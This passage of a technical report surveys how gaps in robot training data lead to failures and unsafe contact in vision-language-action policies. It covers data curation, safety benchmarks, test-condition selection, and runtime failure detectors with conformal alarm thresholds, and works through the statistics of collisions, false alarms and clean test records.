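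The scores are also approximations. Policies that generate actions by removing noise don't provide the log-probability in CUPID's formula. Instead, CUPID uses the squared size of the noise that the model predicts, because the training loss, the obvious substitute, worked poorly. As in the three-plate example, the scores assume that each removal is small and that effects add up, which becomes less accurate as more data is removed. None of the methods determines how much to remove. In ATHENA's 50-task test, removing 10% or 50% of the data gave a better average than removing 25%, which suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly due to chance.

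The scores depend on how many rollouts the team ran and under what conditions. CUPID's rankings settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two simulated tasks and after 50 to 100 on Transport. If the team had collected its rollouts with the original bin, sliding would probably have worked, and CUPID would have ranked the sliding demonstrations higher. It might then have removed the pick-and-place demonstrations that the robot needed once the weight changed.

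Finally, a demonstration can be scored only after someone has recorded it. CUPID can check the quality of a new batch, but if nobody has recorded how to free a wedged glass, the scores can't show how much such a demonstration would help. For future work, Agia and colleagues suggest studying what influential demonstrations have in common and using that to write instructions for operators.

### Filtering out rare situations that matter for safety

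Average success gives little weight to rare events. If knives make up 2% of the table-clearing robot's load and each rollout involves one item, the chance that 25 rollouts include no knife is $0.98^{25}$, or 60%. Even with 100 rollouts, it is 13%. When no rollout includes a knife, the score of a knife demonstration depends entirely on how it affects the handling of plates, glasses and other dishes, and learning a careful grip on a handle may not help with those. TUCO's real-robot version scores only successful rollouts, so a situation in which the robot always fails can't affect TUCO's choices.

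CUPID's knot-tying experiment shows that curation can remove data that looks useful. The robot had to tie a rope in a figure of eight, and the lower-quality demonstrations included retries and recoveries, which teams sometimes record deliberately to make a policy more robust. CUPID mostly kept the smoother demonstrations, and success rose by 38% (apparently percentage points), averaged over filtering and selection. That was the right choice for ordinary attempts, but the result doesn't show how well the filtered policy would do if someone knocked the rope loose. In work by Kshitiz and colleagues, recordings with disturbances did help policies.

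Filtering can also protect rare demonstrations if the rollouts include the failures those demonstrations prevent. In one of ATHENA's real-robot tasks, the arm had to move a box under a shelf and sometimes hit an obstacle because it had learned to drag the box whenever it saw certain surroundings. About a sixth of the demonstrations showed those surroundings together with the obstacle. Filtering increased their share, and success rose from 52% to 74%. Similarly, in the book task, CUPID's filtering made the robot less likely to pull out the lower book and let the upper one fall.

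These are the closest the four studies come to testing the risk. The studies mainly report average success rates, which don't show whether filtering makes dangerous mistakes more common. The formula for $\Psi(\xi)$ could include a larger penalty for dangerous failures, but if such failures are rare, the scores would then depend on one or two rollouts.

For the table-clearing robot, it is safer to keep all recordings linked to the dangerous mistakes listed in the capability description and filter only the rest. The team can also stage rollouts with knives and wedged glasses, and score them separately from rollouts with ordinary dishes. It should then compare the filtered policy with one trained on all the data in those situations. Storing the removed recordings costs little, so the team can put them back if the filtered policy handles knives worse.

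## Testing whether gaps in the data lead to unsafe behaviour

Success rates don't separate harmful failures from harmless ones, so they aren't enough to compare how two policies handle knives. The same is true for every other gap in the data. Before deciding which gaps to fill, a team needs to know which ones lead to harm and which only leave tasks unfinished.

### Three outcomes of a coverage gap

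In a situation its training data doesn't cover, a robot may succeed, fail harmlessly, or carry on as usual and do harm. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a policy trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations of picking up objects and putting them down. It succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials. The success rate stayed roughly the same when a person stood closer to the table than in the training data, but dropped to about 10% when the researchers changed the table's height by a few centimetres.

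Neither figure measures harm. A policy may succeed just as often with a person nearby and still swing the robot's arm into them. Failures also differ in how much damage they do. Suppose the table-clearing robot has only seen tables 75 cm high (an illustrative figure). A table 3 cm lower and a table 3 cm higher are equally far from the training data, and the robot may fail on both. On the lower table, the gripper may close in the air above a plate, and nothing breaks. On the higher one, the same movement may push the gripper down onto the plate and break it.

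A policy outputs movements for any input, so the robot may give no warning before it does harm. Unless the builders add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, the arm may approach a new object as quickly as a familiar one.

### Harm during successful rollouts

A robot can also complete its task and do harm on the way, for example by knocking a glass off the table while carrying a plate to the rack. The plate ends up in the right place, so the rollout counts as a success. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, scored 24 policies for safety as well as success on existing simulated tasks. Besides the two separate rates, they report

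$$\text{SBU} = \Pr[\text{success and unsafe}]$$

the share of all rollouts that reached the goal but broke a safety rule. A rollout is unsafe if, for instance, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, the robot shifts a bystander object by more than 5 mm, or it tilts what it is carrying by more than 15 degrees. A rule applies only if the task doesn't require breaking it, so the tilt rule doesn't apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack.

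Fifteen policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO's tabletop tasks, but 18–28% of their rollouts broke at least one rule. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of the successful rollouts broke at least one. Policies that succeeded more often weren't always safer. GR00T N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than OpenVLA on the tabletop tasks, but 72.0% of its rollouts were safe, compared with 77.4% of OpenVLA's.

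These percentages depend on the thresholds. Fan and colleagues took them from safety standards, hardware limits and earlier work, and describe them as stand-ins for use in a simulator. A salt shaker pushed 6 mm also counts the same as a violent crash, so the team measures severity as well. For a value $m$ above the threshold $\tau$, with $s$ as the level they treat as severe, the depth of the violation is

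$$d = \min\Big(1,\ \frac{m - \tau}{s - \tau}\Big)$$

With a contact limit of 200 newtons and a severe level of 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5 and one of 500 scores 1. A rollout's score is the score of its most severe violation.

Other simulated tests found similar gaps between success and safety. In SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to LIBERO tasks, π0.5 completed 50.88% of the tasks but avoided collisions only 18.69% of the time, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026). If both rates cover the same rollouts, π0.5 completed the task but had a collision in at least 32% of them. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested six navigation agents in a simulator that let them slide along whatever they hit, and found contact in 38.5–56.8% of their successful episodes. When collisions stopped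 the agents from moving forward, their success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 points, which shows that some of their successes had depended on being able to keep moving after a collision.

This unsafe behaviour may have causes other than missing data. The benchmark labels the kitchen tasks as "seen", so they were not new to the policies. A policy trained by behaviour cloning may bump into furniture because the operators did, or because the training loss treats a 5 mm error the same whether the gripper is in open space or next to a wine glass.

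### LIBERO-Safety: tasks and safety measures

Finding out whether data affects safety requires changing the training data and counting collisions separately from other failures. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, did both in simulation. Their benchmark has 75 tasks in five groups:

- grasping an object by a suitable part, such as a handle;
- working with a simulated person;
- moving past obstacles on a table;
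- moving past a human hand that is holding something;
- recognising dangerous instructions.

Each group has three levels of difficulty. In the four groups that involve movement, the hardest level uses conditions the researchers kept out of the training data, such as new obstacles, new hand poses or rephrased instructions. The researchers can't rule out that the models saw something similar in pretraining.

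To make the training data, a person marks a few key positions relative to the target object, and a motion planner finds a path between them that avoids every obstacle. This took 1.8 minutes of human effort per task, compared with 7.4 for teleoperation, and one set of positions can produce many demonstrations. After people screened the results, the dataset had 19,664 collision-free demonstrations of 40 tasks.

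The simulator ends an episode as a failure as soon as the robot breaks a safety rule. Depending on the task, the rules prohibit the robot or the object it is carrying from touching a protected item, or limit the gripper's force on a hand. Every success in this benchmark is therefore safe, unlike in *SafeVLA-Bench*. The collision rate is the share of episodes that end because of a collision.

Of the eight VLAs fine-tuned on this data, π0.5 did best overall. It succeeded in 83–89% of episodes with the simulated person, but in only 51–63% when it had to avoid obstacles or hands. Two other models received the dangerous instructions, each with an image, and classified them as safe or unsafe. One model refused 20% of the most subtly dangerous instructions, and the other refused 36%.

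### Ten times the demonstrations

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 or 500 demonstrations per task and tested how well it moved past unfamiliar hands holding unfamiliar objects. With the larger dataset, the success rate rose from 48.9% to 51.3% and the collision rate fell from 12.7% to 10.0%. The robot also moved slightly faster and more smoothly. Cui and colleagues conclude that more data improves both performance and safety.

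For π0.5, the differences are too small to support that. Success rates on these tasks had a standard deviation of 6.1 points between training runs, more than twice the reported gain. With the main experiments' 150 episodes per group and level, the difference in collision rates has a standard error of about 3.7 points. A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, provides better evidence. Its collision rate fell from 20.0% to 11.7%, a drop of about twice the standard error, and its success rate also improved.

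The extra demonstrations didn't include the hand poses used in the test, so the experiment measures the benefit of adding data around a gap, not of filling it. Both models did much worse than the motion planner, which had the exact position of every object. The planner succeeded in 87.0% of episodes without a collision, so most of the tasks could be done safely.

### Changed layouts

The team also retested the fully trained π0.5 on moving past familiar obstacles on a table, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The last column, calculated for this report, is the share of episodes that ended in neither success nor a collision.

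| Change | Success | Collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 2.7% | 39.3% |
| Image noise | 58.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Starting pose of the robot | 60.3% | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| Camera view | 60.7% | 4.7% | 34.6% |
| Surroundings | 60.0% | 2.0% | 38.0% |
| Unseen object | 56.7% | 3.3% | 40.0% |
| Layout of the objects | 56.3% | 6.3% | 37.4% |

With a new layout, the collision rate more than doubled while success fell by only 1.7 points, so a team tracking success alone would have missed the increase in collisions. Changing the camera view also increased collisions, while success rose slightly.

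The success rate could hold steady because most failures in this test were harmless. For example, the robot hesitated until time ran out, got its arm into a position it couldn't leave, or picked up the wrong object. Only about half of the extra collisions replaced successes, and the rest replaced harmless failures.

The collision counts are small. All the percentages in the table match whole numbers out of 300 episodes, which would mean 8 collisions with the original layout and 19 with the new one. A difference that large would be unusual by chance in a single comparison, but less so as the largest of six. The training data also included varied layouts, starting poses and camera positions, so it is unclear how far each change departed from the data. The table shows that safety can get worse while the success rate barely changes, but it doesn't show that a gap in the data was the cause.

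### Training without obstacles

A control experiment in the same study comes closer to testing whether gaps in the data cause unsafe behaviour. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations without obstacles, then tested them on tasks where safety mattered.

| Fine-tuning | π0.5: success | π0.5: collision | OpenVLA-OFT: success | OpenVLA-OFT: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
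| None | 0.7% | 75.7% | 0.0% | 80.3% |
| Demonstrations without obstacles | 18.7% | 60.3% | 10.7% | 64.0% |

After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations per task that did include obstacles, the same models had collision rates of 10.0% and 11.7% in the test with unfamiliar hands. The comparison is loose, because the two tests may cover different tasks and the datasets may differ in other ways besides obstacles. But both models' collision rates differed by about 50 percentage points between the tests, which is hard to explain unless the missing obstacles were a large part of the cause.

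The policy trained with obstacles also seems to have learned to respond to them instead of memorising detours. When the researchers removed every obstacle from the table, π0.5 moved straight to its target, although all its demonstrations for those tasks included a detour.

### What a simulated benchmark can show

A simulated benchmark is good for comparing policies or datasets because it can test each of them in the same dangerous situation, which nobody could do with a real person's hand. It is much less reliable for estimating how often a real robot will hit something, because simulated contact has the usual errors and LIBERO-Safety's moving obstacles follow straight lines or circles, unlike a child reaching for a cup.

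Cui and colleagues also ran a case study on a real arm. A π0 policy had to move a blue bowl to a white plate, with a fragile bottle in the way. It took the direct route and knocked the bottle over. When a program adjusted the planned movements to keep a minimum distance from obstacles, the arm went round the bottle and finished the task. One case can't validate the simulated rates, but it shows that this type of collision also happens on hardware. Such adjustments can also move the robot into coverage gaps. *VLSA* (2025) reports that its safety layer pushed the robot into states that were rare in the training data, such as unusual heights, where the policy could behave erratically and fail to recover.

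### Choosing real tests with a surrogate model

A team can't test a real robot in every condition, so it has to choose the most informative ones. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) chooses them with a surrogate model, a small statistical model that predicts the robot's score in any condition and how uncertain that prediction is. The tester first runs the robot in 30 random conditions and fits the surrogate to the scores. The program then picks the condition whose result would be most informative, the tester runs the robot in it, and the program refits the surrogate. They repeat this cycle until the budget runs out.

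One of the surrogates, a Gaussian process, relates the scores in two conditions $x$ and $x'$ by

$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\Big(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big)$$

where $\ell_i$ is a length that the program estimates for each factor. If the length for table height is 20 cm, the scores on two tables 5 cm apart have a correlation of $e^{-1/16} = 0.94$, so a test on one largely predicts the other. If it is 5 cm, the correlation is $e^{-1} = 0.37$, and both tables need testing. The version that worked best overall instead used four small neural networks and chose conditions where each network was confident but they disagreed with one another.

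To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned π0 for three tasks and tested it in every condition the arm could reach, combining up to 121 object positions with three table heights and three camera positions. That took 2,331 trials of about a minute each. They then used these results to simulate choosing which conditions to test. Active testing typically needed 20–40 fewer trials to reach the accuracy that random testing achieved within 100.

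The full results also show why counting demonstrations is a poor way to judge coverage. The policy had equal numbers of demonstrations at a low and a high table, 5 cm apart, but did much worse at the low one. These are its average scores, out of 6, for taking the lid off a pot and putting a block inside:

| Camera | Low table | High table |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the scene | 3.43 | 4.06 |
| To the right | 1.00 | 3.83 |

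Most of the difference came from one camera position. A test that kept the camera behind the scene and varied only the table height would have missed the worst combination.

More data didn't remove the difference either. The team recorded new demonstrations in the conditions where the surrogate most confidently predicted low scores, most of which were at the low table. Scores there rose by 0.49 and 0.08 with the two cameras, while scores at the high table rose by 0.78 and 0.84. Recording demonstrations in conditions where failures had actually occurred during testing worked better on both tasks they tried, even though scores in those conditions were higher to begin with. Liao and colleagues can't yet predict which conditions need more demonstrations and which will barely improve with them.

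Liao and colleagues' scores measure progress on the task. A team looking for harm could instead score the peak contact force or the tilt of a full mug, and use the same procedure to search for conditions that make these high. This works less well for occasional events. If the robot breaks a glass once in 50 attempts under the same conditions, a single trial will almost always look safe. Liao and colleagues assumed that the robot behaves nearly the same way each time, as theirs did.

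### Testing with edited images

Majumdar and colleagues avoid arranging the scenes at all. Their program, RoboART, takes photographs of ordinary starting scenes and has an image generator make one change to each, such as a new background or a person near the table. A vision-language model discards edits that don't match the request. RoboART then measures how far the policy's embedding of each edited image lies from its embeddings of ordinary images, and flags those beyond a threshold. With $\alpha_f$ for the share of images flagged after change $f$, the predicted success rate is

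$$R_f \approx 1 - \alpha_f$$

The researchers set the threshold so that the formula matches the robot's actual success rate in ordinary scenes. If the robot normally succeeds 65% of the time, 35% of the ordinary held-out images must lie beyond the threshold. If 90% of the images with a different table height lie beyond it, the formula predicts a 10% success rate at that height.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials, with two policies and twelve changed conditions. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. They then collected data in the three conditions with the lowest predicted success and added it to the training data. Success rose to between two and seven times its earlier level in those conditions, and to between two and five times in some conditions where they had collected no new data.

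An average error of 19 points is acceptable for deciding which conditions to test first, but not for deciding whether a robot is safe. RoboART also predicts only task success. It correctly predicted that a person near the table would affect success much less than a change in table height would, which is useful for a team trying to get more plates into the rack. Testing whether the person is safe requires tracking the arm's movement after the first image.

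### Testing in generated video

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) simulated the robot arm's movements with a video generator instead of a physics simulator. They trained Google's Veo 2 further on robot recordings to predict what the robot's four cameras will show after a given movement. The policy uses these predicted images to choose its next movement, and the video model then predicts the result. Researchers can add a knife or a hand to the first frame with an image editor, so nobody has to put one in front of a real robot.

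The researchers compared the videos with over 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the policy. The predicted success rates were too low, but they ranked the versions accurately in familiar scenes. The predictions also correctly showed that unfamiliar objects reduced success more than new backgrounds or distracting toys. In many of the failures with unfamiliar objects, the robot approached a familiar object instead. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it approached a banana. The same mistake would be dangerous if the familiar object were a knife.

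For the safety tests, a language model helped select scenes with a hazard that neither the image nor the instruction revealed alone. In one published example, the robot was asked to quickly grab a red block close to a person's hand, and it moved to the block and touched the hand. In another, it was asked to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, and it closed the laptop on the scissors, which could break the screen. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

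These tests show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is, because the researchers report examples instead of rates. A video without harm is weak evidence of safety. Each video lasts only eight seconds, which is too short to show a robot loading a dishwasher, and the video model renders small objects in contact poorly and sometimes adds objects that weren't in the scene. Its training data may also have gaps. If the data includes few examples of a glass slipping out of a gripper, the model may show the glass staying put.

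### What a clean test record rules out

Methods that search for failures are good at finding problems, but estimating how often harm occurs takes trials drawn at random from the intended use. If a harmful event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

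$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without harm | Upper 95% limit on the rate | Robot time at two minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | under 3 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 hours |

Eighty trials without a harmful event rule out only harm rates above about 4%. If each trial is one dish and a household uses 30 dishes a day, a robot with a rate just under that limit could still do harm about once a day. A single harmful event in the 80 trials would raise the limit to 5.8%.

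The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Eighty dishes in one kitchen share the same table, lighting and dishwasher, so if harm depends mainly on the kitchen, they provide little more evidence than one trial. Testing one dish in each of 80 kitchens would bring the trials much closer to independence.

Testing a rare hazard separately makes its risk easier to bound. If knives are 2% of the load, 80 ordinary trials will include one or two. If the team instead runs 80 trials with knives and sees no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm with knives is 3.7%, and their contribution to the overall rate is at most 2% × 3.7%, or about 0.07%. It would take about 4,100 ordinary trials to get the same 0.07% limit. The staged trials have to resemble real use, with knives lying under plates and pointing in different directions.

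Results from active testing shouldn't go into this formula. A program that looks for informative or difficult conditions doesn't sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur in use, so the share of harmful trials it produces isn't an estimate of the rate in homes. The team needs separate sets of trials for searching and for measuring.

### How far the link from gap to harm has been shown

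The collisions and other unsafe behaviour described above occurred in simulators, generated video or staged tests. None involved a robot in ordinary use, so they don't show whether gaps in the training data have caused accidents at home or at work, or how often such gaps hurt people there. To trace an accident to a gap, investigators would need the robot's recording of it, a search of the training data for similar situations, and a test of whether training the policy on such situations stops the behaviour. Many models' pretraining data is private, so outside investigators couldn't do the search.

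There is good evidence that gaps cause failures. In the experiments by Majumdar and colleagues, changing the conditions lowered a real robot's success rate, and adding data from the worst conditions raised it again. The evidence that gaps cause collisions comes from one simulated benchmark, mainly from the models trained without obstacles. For contact with people on real hardware, there are only examples. Nobody retrained the Gemini policy with recordings of hands close to blocks, so its contact with a hand could have come from missing data, a shortcut, or a training objective that never penalised such contact.

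Policies also behave unsafely in familiar tasks, which suggests that filling gaps in the data won't be enough to make them safe. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 further with labels for safe and unsafe behaviour, which raised its share of safe rollouts on one set of LIBERO tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%. The tasks stayed the same, so at least some of the violations came from how the policy had learned to act in them.

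The table-clearing team could test the link directly for one hazard by training three policies: one on its existing data, one with 200 added recordings in which a hand reaches for a dish and the robot waits, and one with 200 added recordings of ordinary dishes. The team would then run each policy on a robot next to a dummy hand that measures force. If contact becomes rarer only with the recordings of hands, their absence was a cause. If both additions help equally, the policy needed more data in general. If neither helps, the team can't count on more recordings to protect people's hands and has to stop the robot whenever anyone is within reach.

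## Deciding where the robot may operate and when it must stop

A team that finds a gap in its data can fill it with more recordings. It can also keep the robot out of situations the data doesn't cover, put fixed limits on how the arms move, or monitor each run and stop the robot when a failure seems likely.

### Operating conditions and fixed limits

Recording more data makes sense when the robot often encounters a gap that is rarely dangerous, such as dim kitchens. But recording takes time and may not help much, as Liao and colleagues found with the low table.

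Operating conditions are a written statement of where the robot may work and what it may handle. Each restriction makes the robot less useful. Suppose the table-clearing team excludes the lowest and highest tables, dim light and stacked dishes. If these factors vary independently, the robot is still allowed to do 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, of its intended work, based on the illustrative shares from the earlier list.

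A condition also protects people only if something enforces it. An installer can measure the table once, and the robot can check the light before each run. A ban on knives is much harder to enforce, because a knife may lie under a plate. The robot needs a learned knife detector, which has its own coverage gaps.

Limits on speed, force and distance don't depend on the policy's training data. A separate controller caps the speed and force of the arms whatever the policy outputs, and stops them if a sensor finds a person too close. How close is too close follows from the speeds. If an arm moves at speed $v$ towards a hand that approaches at speed $u$, the system takes time $t$ to react, and the arm then brakes at rate $b$, the gap between them shrinks before the arm stops by

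$$d = (u + v)\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} + u\,\frac{v}{b}$$

If a robot arm moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s², and a person's hand approaches it at 1.5 m/s (all illustrative values), the arm must begin to stop when the hand is 75 cm away. Halving the arm's speed reduces this distance only to 51 cm, because most of it comes from the hand's movement. At either speed, the robot will stand still much of the time if someone is sitting at the table.

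Fixed limits work even for gaps that nobody has listed, but they can't make the policy choose the right movement. A slow arm can still push a glass off the table. The VLSA experiments mentioned earlier also showed that a safety layer can steer the robot into states that are rare in its training data.

### How SAFE estimates the risk of failure

Monitoring can catch failures that still happen within the permitted conditions and limits. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict failure from the numbers a VLA computes internally before it outputs an action. They had noticed in simulation that these numbers were similar when the VLA π0-FAST was failing, even on different tasks, so one detector might work for many tasks, including some it wasn't trained on.

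The method has five steps:

1. Run the policy on several tasks and label each run as a success or a failure. Nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong.
2. At each decision, read the internal numbers from the policy's last layer and combine them into one list, $e_t$.
3. Train a small network to turn these lists into a risk score.
4. Use the scores of other successful runs to set an alarm threshold for each moment.
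5. During use, raise an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold. The robot then stops, or a person takes over.

In one version, the score after $t$ decisions is a running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the trained network and $\sigma$ converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. Training raises the total score for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. If the detector adds 0.1 at each decision while a plate is secure and 0.8 once it starts to slip, the score is 1 after ten normal decisions and 5 after five more during the slip. The calculation takes less than a millisecond per decision, so it hardly slows the robot.

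Other monitors need no examples of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one called Sentinel, which checks for inconsistent behaviour and a lack of progress on the task. Its consistency check compares successive action chunks where they overlap in time, since a policy whose planned actions keep changing may be failing. The original check samples 256 possible actions at each decision, which is impractical for a large VLA. With ten samples, the check was less accurate on average than SAFE in simulation.

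### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past examples so that new examples of the same kind exceed it no more often than a chosen rate. Suppose the team has 99 successful runs that it did not use to train the detector. It records the highest score in each run and sets the threshold at the 90th lowest of these scores. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

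In general, with $n$ successful runs and a chosen false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the lowest. The method can't promise a rate below $1/(n+1)$, so a limit of 1% needs at least 99 successful runs.

SAFE uses functional conformal prediction, which lets the threshold change during a run, because a cumulative score of 3 may be normal after 50 decisions but alarming after five. The threshold at time $t$ is the average score of successful runs at that time plus a margin. The method sets the margins so that a new successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

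The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the calibration runs and the new run are similar enough in origin that their order carries no information. Runs recorded in the team's own test kitchen don't satisfy this assumption if the robot will work in other people's homes.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms during successful runs. A detector that gave each run a random score would satisfy it, yet would catch only about 10% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate. Measuring the share of failures a detector catches requires testing it on failed runs.

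### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 2% of the table-clearing robot's runs fail. Its detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the successful runs. For 1,000 runs, this gives:

| Outcome | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run would fail | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| The run would succeed | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16%, are real. With $p$ for the failure rate, $c$ for the share of failures caught and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

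$$\Pr[\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}] = \frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,f}$$

If each run is one dish and the household uses 30 dishes a day, the owner gets about three or four alarms a day, but a real one only about every other day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%.

Gu and colleagues write that an alarm indicates a failure "with nominal confidence $1-\alpha$", which would be 90% here. They confuse the share of successful runs that raise no alarm with the share of alarms that are real. These shares are equal in this example only if half of all runs fail. Their real-robot tests had 30 successes and 30 failures per task, so the results don't show how many alarms would be false on a robot that rarely fails.

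The robot's response to an alarm should therefore depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Slowing down for a few seconds does little harm, so the robot can do it often. If it called the owner 98 times for nothing, the owner would learn to ignore it. Stopping can also do harm if the arm is holding a knife near someone or balancing a glass on the edge of the rack. The team needs a safe way to end each kind of movement, such as lowering the dish onto the table, and has to test it like any other task.

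### Detecting failures on new tasks

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on tasks absent from its training data. They used ROC-AUC to measure how well SAFE's scores separated failed runs from successful ones. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. Across four simulated tests, SAFE averaged 77–78% on the new tasks, compared with 74% for the best alternative.

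On a real arm, no detector scored above 64% on new tasks. The team thinks this is because the 13 real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. A detector at that level gives some information about risk but is not reliable enough to protect a person.

The false-alarm guarantee also failed in three of the five test settings, where SAFE raised false alarms more often than the chosen rate. In the other two, the false-alarm rates were close to the chosen ones. The team had set the thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones, where the exchangeability assumption may not hold.

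Moving the robot to a new kitchen can have the same effect. If successful runs in dim light score higher than those in the calibration data, the robot will stop too often. If failures in the new kitchen score low, the robot will miss them, and the owner will have no warning that the threshold has stopped working.

### Calibrating with deliberate changes

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to make the calibration data more like the conditions the robot would face in use. They added distracting objects or clutter to ordinary scenes, reworded the instructions, or did both, and then ran the policy again. They added these runs to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold, but did not change the policy.

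The evaluation compared SAFECAST with SAFE under larger changes, including new objects, lighting and starting positions. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Policy and test | F1, always predicting failure | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | ROC-AUC, SAFE | ROC-AUC, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
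| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE in every row, although its largest gain in ROC-AUC, for OpenVLA, is the only one of the four that the paper doesn't mark as statistically significant. But for π0 on the real robot, predicting failure every time gave a higher F1 than either detector. That rule scored 0.73 because many of the test runs failed (about 58%, judging by that score). If only 2% of runs failed, its F1 would be about 0.04.

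These ROC-AUC figures aren't comparable with the 64% above. Rajaprakash and colleagues calculated the area from nine threshold settings, and the rule that always predicts failure scored 0 instead of the usual 0.5. So a value below 0.5 in the table doesn't mean a detector is worse than guessing.

Two of their findings could make calibration easier. In simulation, changing images and instructions together worked better than changing either alone. A detector trained on simulated runs, with its threshold set on real ones, also did better than one that used only the smaller set of real runs for both steps.

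However, there were few real successes. For π0, the calibration data had 14 successful ordinary runs and nine with deliberate changes. By the simple formula above, 23 runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 4%, even if they perfectly match the conditions in which the robot is used.

They also won't match real use perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that SAFECAST doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may do worse under changes nobody included. A supervised pilot in homes like those of its future owners would give the table-clearing robot a better calibration set. The team would then set a new threshold whenever it changed the policy.

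### Unfamiliar inputs and coming failures

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested unfamiliarity and failure separately in simulation. OpenVLA was run 1,400 times on ten tasks with a changed background, camera position, instruction, lighting, image noise, object layout or starting pose, and it succeeded in 751 runs (54%). The failure rate depended on the kind of change, ranging from 27.5% with a new layout to 77.5% with a moved camera.

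The program works in two stages. The first checks whether the starting image and instruction are unfamiliar and, if so, classifies the kind of change. The second runs only for unfamiliar inputs and estimates the risk of failure from the kind of change, the robot's movements so far and an average of the policy's internal numbers.

The first stage flagged 85% of the changed inputs and 6% of the ordinary ones. This breakdown of the changed runs follows from the published counts:

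| First stage's decision | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 580 | 604 |
| Familiar | 171 | 45 |

A robot that stopped at every input flagged as unfamiliar would have abandoned 580 runs that succeeded and continued with 45 that failed. Under VLA-Scope's rules, those 45 runs never get a risk score.

The warning system flagged only 61% of new layouts, the lowest rate for any type of change. New layouts caused the fewest failures in this test, but collisions rose with new layouts in the LIBERO-Safety test. A warning system can therefore be worst at detecting a change that affects safety more than success.

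The second stage improved as the runs went on. Across all the changed runs, which lasted at most 220 actions, its ROC-AUC was 0.69 after 10 actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60. SAFE's running-total version scored 0.81 after 60 actions on the same data.

Using only the score at the 60th action, VLA-Scope caught 71% of failures and wrongly flagged 13% of successes. But a robot that stops at the first alarm would have had 50 earlier chances to stop. By the 60th action, the score had crossed the alarm level at least once in 84% of failures and 51% of successes. If those rates held for a robot that fails in 2% of runs, only about 3% of its alarms would be real. A useful comparison of detectors therefore includes the false-alarm rate over a whole run.

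Zhu and colleagues held out whole tasks for testing, but the first stage had learned from examples of all seven kinds of change. A simpler method, which used no such examples and measured the distance to the nearest ordinary input, had a ROC-AUC of 0.82 instead of 0.95. The lower figure may be a better guide to how the robot would react to something nobody thought of, such as a person standing behind the table.

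### Failures that cause no alarm

All these detectors learn from whether the robot completed its task. Fan and colleagues found that successful runs can still be unsafe, but training lowers the risk score for those runs too. A team that wants warnings of harm has to label runs by whether they caused harm. A good robot rarely causes harm, so the team would need staged tests to get many examples.

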